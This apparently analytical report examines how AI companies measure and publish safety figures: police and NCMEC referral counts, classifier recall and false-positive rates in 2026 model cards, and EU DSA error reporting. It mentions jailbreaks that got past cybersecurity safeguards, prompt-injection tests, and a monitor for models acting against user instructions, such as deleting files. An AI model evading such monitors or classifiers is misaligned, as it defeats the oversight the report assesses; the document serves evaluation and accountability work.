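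Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material and said it had greatly reduced false positives. Across all its businesses, its 2025 total is now 1,120,171 counting reports filed, or 26,500 counting only confirmed reports. Both figures are correct, but the larger one mainly reflects how low Amazon set its threshold.

NCMEC also publishes information about the quality of reports, which a raw total doesn't show. It calls a report a "referral" if the company provides enough information for police to act on, and "informational" if it doesn't or if the image is already widely known. For 2025, it also named 12 companies more than half of whose reports lacked enough information to locate the offence, including Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. OpenAI isn't on the list, which is modest evidence that its reports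 are more useful than Amazon's were.

### Incentives to report too much or too little

Amazon's case shows why a company might report too much. A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse material, while a false alarm does it very little harm. False alarms mostly burden NCMEC and the police. In 2025, NCMEC had to find about 53,000 urgent reports among 21.3 million.

Companies now face similar pressure over violence. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify police about threats before the Tumbler Ridge attack (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). Whatever the court decides, AI companies' lawyers will probably advise them to refer more borderline cases to police. A rise in reports over the next few years could therefore reflect fear of lawsuits more than an increase in dangerous users.

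Companies also have reasons to report too little. A high number of police referrals makes a product look dangerous, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will report them. OpenAI has also argued that too many referrals would harm users. It told *The Globe and Mail* that a young person could suffer "distress" if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, a law firm, represents Adam Raine's parents in their case against OpenAI and criticizes the company's decision.

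The civil-liberties objection involves harms more serious than "distress". People write about violence in fiction, in anger and in fear, and a reviewer who has never met them can easily misjudge what they mean. Police visits to people in a mental health crisis sometimes end in injury or death. A user wrongly reported to the police may never learn why officers came and would have little chance to correct the record. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint also raises the problem that investigators who see only the user's half of a conversation can't tell whether the chatbot suggested or encouraged the plan.

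One reply is that other professions already accept some of this risk. Since California's 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling, many US states have required or allowed psychotherapists to warn others when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison supports some duty to report, but probably a narrow one, because therapists know their patients and the usual rule requires an identifiable victim. OpenAI's current criteria do not require the user to name a target.

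CIPPIC, by contrast, argues that companies now make these decisions without public accountability or enforceable consequences for mistakes. That criticism applies equally to companies that refer too many people and those that refer too few. It is a good reason to publish more about how companies make referrals, even for someone who thinks they should make fewer.

### Figures that would make the count useful

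The most useful addition would be the number of accounts that staff reviewed. OpenAI's April post describes several stages. Software flags an account or conversation, trained staff assess it and escalate the more serious cases for a deeper investigation, and the company notifies police of those that meet its threshold. OpenAI publishes only the number of cases it refers to police. Two hundred referrals from 400 investigations would suggest that staff escalate only the clearest cases, while 200 from 40,000 would suggest a sensitive detector or a strict final threshold. The company should count accounts rather than flags, because one person can trigger many flags. OpenAI's systems flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations several times, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to the Canadian government from McGill University researchers (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

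A regulator also needs to know which version of the threshold applied and when it changed. Publishing the full criteria might help some users avoid detection, but a company could give them to the regulator in confidence and publish only the dates of changes. It could also apply the old and new criteria to the same sample of cases. In the earlier example, this would show that the change in criteria raised referrals from 40 to 440, so readers could discount the increase. OpenAI may already have much of the data for this comparison from the reassessment it told Solomon about.

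The share of referrals that police acted on would help to distinguish useful reports from defensive ones. It would be imperfect, since a busy police force may ignore a good report and a cautious force may follow up on every one. Another option, suggested by NCMEC's categories, is to ask the recipient whether each report contained enough information to act on. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, who could record this for each report. An auditor could also use the police records to check the company's total.

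None of these figures would include cases like Tumbler Ridge, where a company saw a warning sign and decided not to report it. To find such cases, a company would have to check its records whenever police publicly identified the attacker in a killing or attempted mass attack. It would check whether that person had an account, whether its software had flagged the account, and whether it had told anyone. OpenAI did this after Tumbler Ridge and found the second account. A regulator could require the same check for every attack on its own list, so that a company couldn't improve its figure by choosing which attacks to investigate. The numbers would be small, and some attackers would have used false names or deleted their chats. But reporting five missed attackers alongside 200 referrals would give the public a much better idea of a company's safeguards than reporting the referrals alone.

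## Classifier recall in model cards

A chatbot company can show a suicidal user a hotline number, or warn the police about a planned attack, only if its classifier flags the conversation. Recall is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier flags. Regulators probably need this number more than any other, but it is the hardest to measure because it requires counting the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

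### Estimating what a classifier missed

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion messages in a month, and its classifier correctly flags 80,000 dangerous ones. To look for misses, reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages and find no dangerous ones.

Finding no dangerous messages in a review does not show that the classifier caught nearly everything. If it had missed 200,000 dangerous messages, or one in every 5,000, reviewers who read 10,000 messages would find two on average, but would still have about a 14% chance of finding none.

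To work out how many misses a clean sample can rule out, let *p* be the share of unflagged messages that are dangerous. The chance that all *n* messages in a random sample are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

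The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is known as the rule of three. If *n* random checks turn up nothing, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 messages that is 0.03%, and 0.03% of roughly a billion unflagged messages is 300,000. The lowest recall consistent with the sample is therefore

$$\frac{80{,}000}{80{,}000 + 300{,}000} \approx 21\%$$

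At the other extreme, the classifier may have missed almost nothing. After reading 10,000 messages, the company knows only that recall is between 21% and nearly 100%. Larger samples narrow the range if they also turn up nothing.

| Unflagged messages read, none dangerous | Most that the classifier could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 73% |
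| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 96% |

Reading a million messages at one a minute would take eight people about a year. The limits also assume that reviewers recognise every dangerous message they see. If they recognise only half, the limit in the first row doubles to 600,000 and the lowest possible recall falls to 12%.

Estimating precision takes far less work than estimating recall. If 80% of the flagged messages are dangerous, reading 400 flagged messages gives an estimate to within about four percentage points.

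Random sampling does not work for the rarest harms. If 50 of the billion messages were serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, a sample of a million would probably contain none of them. Companies have to rely on test sets for these harms, and the results apply to live traffic only if the test cases resemble it.

### Catch rates in four model cards

Four model cards from 2026 show what developers publish about classifier recall. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. A September card from OpenAI covers the more capable GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also from September, covers Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of its latest model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, from July, covers one of Google's smaller models.

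The cards include results from two outside groups. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models, and Gray Swan, a security company, tested Anthropic's. In the table, "unstated" means the developer does not give the detail in the text alongside the result.

| Test | Share caught | Test cases | Number of cases | Error bars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology, GPT-5.6 | 94.8% | Real conversations, cases from OpenAI's investigators, synthetic examples | Unstated | Unstated | Classifiers |
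| OpenAI: cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 | 80.6% | The same kinds of case | Unstated | Unstated | Classifiers |
| OpenAI: six new biology tasks | 93.5% | "Key prompts" from testers attempting the tasks | Unstated | Unstated | OpenAI's "defense stack" |
| SecureBio: GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | Requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse | Unstated | Unstated | Classifiers and the model's own refusals |
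| SecureBio: GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | Requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse | Unstated | Unstated | Classifiers and the model's own refusals |
| Anthropic: harmful cyber use, Fable 5.1 | Classifiers "fully saturate" the test | Harmful examples from several categories | Unstated | Unstated | Classifiers |
| Gray Swan: Fable 5.1 | 100 of 100 harmful questions, 98 of 100 dual-use ones | Questions that Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answered | 200 | Unstated | Classifiers and the model's own refusals |
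| Google DeepMind: child safety | Met the thresholds for launch | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states, alongside its results, the threshold above which its classifiers flag a message.

The two biology results for GPT-5.6 are almost 30 points apart. OpenAI's classifiers caught 94.8% of the cases in its own test, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio's test was more lenient in one respect, because it also counted an answer as a refusal if the model avoided the substance of the question. But SecureBio may have drawn a stricter line between dangerous and harmless requests. According to OpenAI, SecureBio also noted that the answers it counted as failures varied widely in risk. The 66.2% therefore does not mean that a third of people seeking a biological weapon got useful help.

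The choice between the two recall figures greatly changes the estimate of missed messages, though. In the example of a billion messages, a classifier that caught 80,000 dangerous ones would have missed about 4,400 if its recall were 94.8%, but about 41,000 if it were 66.2%.

Without the number of test cases, readers can't tell how much of a result is luck. If OpenAI's biology test had 250 cases, the 95% margin of error around 94.8% would be about three points either way. With 2,500 cases, it would be under one point. Gray Swan's result is easier to interpret because the number of questions is public. Its attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions, so by the rule of three, the attacker's true success rate on similar questions could be as high as 3%.

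Anthropic's result has a different weakness, saturation. When a classifier gets essentially everything right on a test, the test can't show whether the next version is any better or how far recall would fall on harder cases. The text beside Anthropic's chart pools several categories of harmful cyber use without describing where the examples came from.

OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the combined recall of its two classifier stages. The first, faster stage checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity, and the second, slower stage examines only the messages that the first passes on. If each stage catches 95% of the dangerous messages that reach it, the whole system catches about 90%. A company with identical software could report 95% by giving recall for the second stage alone.

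### Easy, synthetic and preselected cases

A company can change a classifier's measured recall considerably by changing the mix of test cases. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of blatant requests for help with something dangerous and 60% of subtle ones. The table shows its recall on three tests of 1,000 cases each.

| Blatant cases | Subtle cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 95.1% |
| 500 | 500 | 79.5% |
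| 100 | 900 | 63.9% |

Each of these could be a reasonable test. A company that wants to know how many dangerous messages get through should test on a mix of messages that matches its live traffic, while one that worries mainly about skilled attackers should include more subtle cases.

OpenAI says it designed the test to be challenging, with borderline cases from real traffic, so the classifier's recall on ordinary dangerous messages may be higher than 94.8%. The test set also includes conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch. These cases are useful, but someone at OpenAI had to find them first, so they differ from the misses that nobody has found.

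OpenAI uses synthetic examples to cover dangerous behaviour that it hasn't seen in real traffic. This is sensible, since a company shouldn't wait for a real attempt to build a biological weapon before testing whether its classifier can detect one. But synthetic examples may resemble one another in ways that real messages don't, which could make them easier to detect, especially if OpenAI also trained the classifier on examples from the same source. Separate recall figures for real and synthetic cases would show whether this matters, but OpenAI doesn't report them.

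Even a test made entirely of real traffic can be too easy. For one test of how Fable 5.1's safeguards treat requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. A probe is a simple detector that looks for patterns inside the model as it works. Suppose there are 100 dangerous conversations, the probes flag 80 of them, and the safeguards block 76 of those 80. The company would measure a block rate of 95%, but if the safeguards also miss the 20 conversations that the probes missed, true recall is 76%.

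How serious this is for Anthropic depends on how similar its two detection systems are. Its safeguards start with a probe that screens all traffic, but that may not be the probe it used for sampling. The test was hard enough to reveal some failures, since the safeguards on an older model, Claude Sonnet 5, did not block all the harmful requests.

Tests also become easy to pass once a company has fixed the failures they contain. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to help with something its safeguards should block. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and on 0% after further work. OpenAI says the 0% applies to that specific attack.

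However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Recall on a fixed set of cases can't measure how a classifier performs against people who keep adapting to it, so a classifier can have high recall and still be jailbroken.

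### Setting the threshold on the test data

A classifier typically gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold. A company that chooses the threshold after seeing how the test cases scored can get any recall it likes by accepting more false alarms.

If a company tests a classifier on 20 dangerous messages and sets the threshold just below their lowest score, measured recall is guaranteed to be 100%. A new dangerous message of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below all the others. Expected recall on new messages is therefore about 95%. In one out of every 20 such tests, true recall would be under 86%.

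The effect is smaller in larger tests. With 1,000 dangerous messages, the same procedure would give an expected recall of about 99.9% on similar messages. A company can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and measuring recall on another. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says, alongside its recall results, whether it did this.

### Counting messages or conversations

Recall also depends on whether the company counts messages or conversations. Suppose there are 10 dangerous conversations, each with 10 dangerous messages. A classifier flags three messages in each of nine conversations and none in the tenth. Its recall is 27% if the company counts messages and 90% if it counts conversations.

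The higher figure is fair if one flag stops the conversation early. It is misleading if the flag comes after the user has received most of the help, or if the company blocks a single answer and lets the conversation continue. A regulator would need to know how far into a conversation the flag usually comes and what happens after it.

OpenAI publishes separate figures for prompts (written by users) and generations (written by the model). These figures show how much the choice of unit can matter.

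| GPT-5.6 classifiers | Recall on prompts | Recall on generations | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI does not define "overall" beside these figures, but it probably counts a case as caught if the classifiers flag either the prompt or the model's answer. If so, it could accurately have reported 87.7%, 89.7% or 94.8% as its recall for biology.

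The table also shows roughly how much a second check adds. If the checks on prompts and answers missed cases independently, together they would catch about 99% of biology cases and 95% of cybersecurity cases. The overall figure for cybersecurity is only 0.8 points higher than the figure for answers alone. The two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases, so adding layers of safeguards does not necessarily multiply protection. This calculation assumes that OpenAI used the same cases for all three columns.

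### Traffic that the figure leaves out

A classifier can't catch anything in traffic that it never screens. If *s* is the share of dangerous traffic that passes through the classifier and *r* is its recall on that traffic, then

$$\text{recall on all traffic} = s\,r$$

A classifier with 95% recall that screens only 70% of dangerous traffic catches about 67% of the total, but the company can still truthfully publish the 95% figure.

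OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their first-stage misuse classifiers as screening all conversations, which would make *s* equal to 1. But the safeguards vary by model and by user. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not Luna, a new kind of classifier that reads patterns inside the model. OpenAI's recall table gives one set of figures without naming a model, so readers can't tell whether Luna's recall is lower. Both companies also loosen some restrictions for vetted users, such as security researchers, so a recall figure for the standard product may not apply to them.

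A newer monitor, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra, covers only part of the model's work. It checks whether the model itself is acting against a user's instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. OpenAI does not apply it on one of its developer interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On another, the monitor can raise an alert about some requests but can't automatically pause the conversation. Any recall figure for this monitor would need to be reported with the share of Astra's work that it covers.

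A model's safety figures can differ greatly depending on how people access it. In Anthropic's tests without classifiers, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests when developers accessed it directly and to 99.53% in Anthropic's own app, which adds safety instructions. The failure rate was about 11 times as high with direct access. Anthropic publishes both figures with error bars. A company that published only the result for its app would give an accurate figure for most ordinary users but understate the failure rate for products that connect to the model directly.

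A measurement can also leave out people whose conversations the classifiers screen. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the final reply in each. It then used software to label the replies, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. This sample is much closer to real use than a set of difficult prompts is, but it excludes conversations with images or audio, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more likely to opt out. The exercise also measures how often the model produces harmful content, not the share of harmful content that the classifiers catch.

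### Comparing one card with the next

Comparing a company's recall with its past results works only if the test stays the same, but tests often change for good reasons. OpenAI introduced harder tests of disallowed content because models had nearly saturated the older ones, and it built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories in the GPT-5.6 card. Anthropic retired the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym because it was saturated. It also replaced a test of online influence operations with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful.

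A reader who compares two model cards may mistake a harder test for a decline, or the omission of a bad result for an improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, complains that many of OpenAI's measurements are incompatible with those in its past cards. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic run their detailed tests on each other's models, which would at least give readers something to compare a score with.

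The simplest remedy is to rerun the new test on older models, which both companies often do. When Anthropic changed an automated test of how well its safeguards resist attack, it removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, and retested three earlier models alongside Fable 5.1. Readers can fairly compare the four models within the new card, though they can't compare these results with those in earlier cards.

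Retesting can also reveal that an older model was weaker than it appeared. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors. In September, it published results from another set of jailbreak tests.

| Share of attempts that the model resisted | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological requests | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
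| Cybersecurity requests | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The July statement was consistent with these figures, because GPT-5.5 did just as badly. But few readers would have guessed that a model "comparable" to its predecessors resisted only a tenth of severe biological attacks in a test of this kind. The comparison in OpenAI's September card may also exaggerate the improvement, because earlier models were bound to score badly if the company collected attacks that had already worked on them. OpenAI ran its July jailbreak test on the model without classifiers, and probably did the same in September, so real attackers would have faced further safeguards.

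Some changes prevent anyone from checking a company's earlier claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content. By the time real figures were available, OpenAI had changed its forecasting method and measurements so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It says it will try to allow such checks in future cards. Until it does, readers have to take the accuracy of the forecasts largely on trust, although OpenAI did test the new method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with real traffic.

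Saturated tests create the opposite problem when companies keep them. One test in the OpenAI card measures whether a model ignores malicious instructions hidden in material from connected apps. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version that covers search results, Sol scored 0.910. Averaging Sol's two scores would give about 0.96, even though the first test no longer distinguishes between the models. OpenAI reports the scores separately, so readers can ignore the uninformative one.

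An average can hide a bad result in one area. Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas, and in tests without the app's safety instructions, Fable 5.1's overall score was 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5's. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs. If all 16 areas had equal weight, Fable 5.1 must have scored at least 13 points lower than Opus 5 in that area. Anthropic names the area and explains that its grading was deliberately strict, counting some answers that discouraged drug use as harmful. Without these details, the average would have looked like a slight decline in every area.

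For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI averages its cybersecurity safety score over eight sources of test cases, giving each source equal weight. If a model scored 0.98 on seven sources and 0.50 on the eighth, its average would be 0.92. Equal weighting prevents one large, easy source from dominating the result, but publishing the eight scores would be more useful.

### Relative results and inherited figures

Google often reports how a model's safety results compare with an earlier model's without giving the absolute numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the results of automated safety tests as changes from the previous model. The card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite describes the model's content-safety performance as "similar or improved" compared with its predecessor. Google also gave no absolute numbers for policy violations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, according to the AI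 Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT.

A relative result can show that recall hasn't dropped suddenly, but not how high it is. An improvement of two points could mean going from 50% to 52% or from 97% to 99%. And if a company calls any change of up to one point "similar", recall could fall from 95% to 90% over five releases without any card reporting a decline.

Sometimes a new card relies on an old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, which covers new versions of Sol and Luna, refers readers to the July card for details of the safeguards. In September OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But OpenAI explains that it has to train and tune its newest classifiers separately for each model, because the patterns they look for differ between models. The July recall figures may therefore not hold for the later models, even if the safeguards have the same design.

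Companies can also change a model's safeguards once it is in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that relaxing a filter's threshold or swapping in a different classifier, even for some users or at certain times of day, can make an earlier assessment out of date. So the company should measure recall again after each significant change.

A company can also release a model before publishing its card. By April 2025, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite promising at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish information about its models' capabilities and risks. Google said that it had tested the model before release and would publish a card, but until then users had no card describing the model's safeguards.

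As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found public reporting on outside assessments "sparse and inconsistent". Cards often left out the methods, and some did not name the evaluators. The 2026 cards name several outside testers and describe some of their methods, so reporting has not got worse in every respect. But readers still can't use these cards to track one company's recall over time, because the cards mostly omit the details needed to show that two figures are comparable.

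### Why developers withhold details

Developers' main argument for withholding details is that publishing them would help attackers. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of its card as a public summary of an internal report that also contains information attackers could use. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. A list of the prompts a classifier missed would be dangerous to publish. A breakdown of recall by narrow topic could show attackers where to focus, and the exact threshold could help them judge how close they were to being flagged.

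Privacy is another reason for caution, as it is with crisis referrals. Anthropic used a language model to grade its samples of real traffic, partly to avoid exposing individual users. Companies also have reason not to publish their test cases, because developers might train later classifiers on them, even by accident, which would raise the scores without improving performance on new cases.

These arguments do not apply to most of the gaps in the table of catch rates. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning whether a figure of 94.8% comes from 250 cases or 2,500. The same is true of the margin of error, the share of synthetic cases, the unit of counting, and whether the company chose its threshold on separate data. OpenAI already publishes that its classifiers missed about a fifth of the dangerous cybersecurity cases in its test, which is more sensitive than any of these details.

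Companies can also share confidential details with a few outsiders. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute the exact wording of its policies and let it see the classifiers' decisions in real time, which ordinary users can't do. OpenAI also shared descriptions of its most sensitive biological scenarios with selected outside experts. A developer could similarly give a regulator its thresholds and its recall for each topic in confidence, while publishing the size of the test and the margin of error.

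## False-positive rates

Classifiers also flag some harmless conversations by mistake. Even when the false-positive rate is well below 1%, as it often is, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong.

### One classifier, four error rates

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 90 of the dangerous conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, is therefore 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%.

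A company that has to report its "error rate" could truthfully give any of these figures.

| Possible meaning of "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations that the classifier flags | 1,000 of 999,900 | 0.1% |
| All conversations that it sorts wrongly | 1,010 of 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Flags that the company reverses on appeal, if it reverses 20 | 20 of 1,090 | 1.8% |
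| Flags that are wrong | 1,000 of 1,090 | 92% |

A company that can choose which number to report has an obvious reason to pick a small one, but the false-positive rate is still useful. It measures how likely the classifier is to flag a harmless conversation, which matters to users. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, so a regulator can compare services with different amounts of dangerous traffic. Precision matters more to whoever has to act on the flags. The harm from false positives also depends on the response, since a thousand unnecessary hotline notices would do little harm and a thousand unnecessary police referrals would do a great deal.

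Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the same mistakes in both ways. Of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Of everything it removed, about one item in ten was a mistake. The two figures are linked:

$$\text{share of all posts wrongly removed} = \text{share of posts removed} \times (1 - \text{precision})$$

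Meta removed less than 1% of all posts, so wrongful removals would have made up less than 1% of posts even if every removal had been wrong.

The highlights of Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeated only the smaller figure. They also disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Companies don't always choose the number that makes them look best, though. Meta has since gone back to the less flattering measure, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) leads with precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

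### The EU's duty to report errors

The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that plain accuracy is unsuitable because violations are rare.

The EU's standard templates are more specific and ask for accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method behind each figure. But a company can still choose what data to use, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees. The company can have people check a random sample of removals, or simply count how many removals it reversed after a complaint.

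The false-positive rate can be far lower than the share of flags that are wrong, as YouTube's figures for late 2025 illustrate. Alongside its 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content, YouTube reported 86.35% precision, according to Trujillo and colleagues, which means about 14% of its flags were wrong. If all three figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and the software wrongly flagged only about three in every million harmless ones.

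Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all come from the same set of items, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least 89%. Snapchat may have used different samples or averaged the figures across countries. A regulator could check any report for this kind of inconsistency in seconds.

Before the templates, companies chose their own measures. The table covers the first half of 2025, except for OpenAI's figure, which comes from its report for 2024. Google's figures come from its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

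| Service | Published figure | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|
| Google ads | 0.17% | Fully automated decisions that a human review overturned |
| Google Search | About 99% | Typical precision of its newer spam detectors |
| Google Maps | 88% | Correct decisions in a random sample of all contributions |
| Google Play apps | Under 1% | Automated actions that Google reversed on appeal |
| Google Shopping | Under 0.05% | Actions that Google reversed on appeal |
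| Facebook and Instagram | 4.1% | Automated removals that Meta later restored |
| OpenAI | 42% improvement | Score on an internal test, compared with an older model |

Google measured error rates differently across its services, so they can't be compared directly. Maps has by far the highest reported rate, with 12% of decisions wrong, against less than 0.05% for Shopping. But Google had people check a random sample of decisions on Maps, whereas on Shopping it counted only the mistakes that somebody appealed. This is another example of surveillance bias, in which looking harder for mistakes leads to more being reported. The Maps figure also combines wrongful removals with fake reviews that the software left up, so readers can't tell how many of the errors were false positives.

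OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* gives no error rate. Its section on accuracy and error says that people usually review the violations that can lead to a ban. For automated moderation of GPTs, the customised chatbots that users publish, it cites a new model that scored 42% better on "area under precision recall curve", which averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. That could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.65 to 0.92, and a regulator could not work out from either how many GPTs OpenAI wrongly removed.

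OpenAI reported its 2025 figures in the EU's standard templates. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does not itself give an error rate, and cautions that the data may not be comparable with other services' figures. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the extra obligations by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

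Companies that run AI services can collect better figures than these. Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall, over-blocking and under-blocking for the filters on Bing's AI-enhanced search.

### Counting mistakes through appeals

Several figures in the table depend on users to find the mistakes. Suppose a company removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal only 2% of the wrongful removals and win every appeal, the company reverses 200 removals and reports an error rate of 0.2% (200 out of 100,000), although the true rate is 10%.

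The reported rate will rise to 2% if the company makes appealing easy enough that 20% of those people do it. It will fall to 0.1% if the company rejects half of the valid appeals. The software makes the same mistakes in both cases, so a company can report a lower rate by treating its users worse.

On Google Shopping, users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google reversed 71% of the actions whose appeals it closed. Reversals therefore made up less than 0.05% of all automated actions. Google could have used either figure to describe its automated moderation, but neither is a good estimate of how often the software is wrong. The true rate is probably well below 71%, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. It could also be well above 0.05%, because many sellers may not bother to appeal.

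According to Facebook's report for the EU (Meta, 2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the first half of 2025, received 2.25 million complaints about removals, and restored 786,034 items. The restored items equal 35% of complaints but only 3.3% of removals. Two of the report's categories have almost the same rate of restored items.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Complaints | Items restored | Share of removals restored | Share of complaints that succeeded |
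|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 2.5% | 94% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals in both categories, but it may not have been equally accurate in both. Users complained about 21% of the hateful conduct removals and usually lost. They complained about fewer than 3% of the cybersecurity removals and nearly always won, so many of the cybersecurity posts whose removal drew no complaint may well have broken no rule either. Another possible explanation is that Meta discovered a faulty rule and restored a large batch of posts at once. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concern removals from earlier periods.

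Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", and calls its 4.1% overturn rate only a rough indicator of accuracy. A few months later, it estimated that up to 10% of removals on Facebook and up to 13% on Instagram were wrong, which suggests that the overturn rate understates errors. The comparison is loose because those estimates are worldwide and aren't limited to automated removals.

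Agarwal and colleagues point out that successful appeals still give a minimum for the number of wrong removals, because a company that reverses a removal on the original evidence has conceded a mistake. Suppose a company promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% were wrong, so it broke its promise, however few people appealed. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the successful appeals didn't involve real mistakes, for example because the company restored posts out of goodwill.

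This test can only show that a company missed its target, not that it met it, because a low number of reversals may just mean that few people appealed. The test also needs a target that the company set in advance, which EU law doesn't require. The paper suggests requiring one but acknowledges that companies would be tempted to set targets that are very easy to meet.

The scale of the appeals system suggests the test could be worth running. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and that the platforms overturned around 30% of them.

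Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, although its verdict doesn't bind the company. In the first half of 2025, these bodies ruled on 12 disputes with YouTube and decided against it in all 12. Google implemented none of the verdicts. Twelve cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, and users probably pursue only their strongest complaints that far. But if a company counts only the decisions it reverses as errors, it leaves out any mistakes it doesn't admit.

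### Refusal rates for Anthropic's classifiers

AI developers often use refusals to measure false positives. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then uses a language model to generate training examples from it.

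*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested its classifiers on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of 19 refused conversations. With so few cases, the estimate is imprecise. If the classifiers caused 19 refusals and prevented none, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

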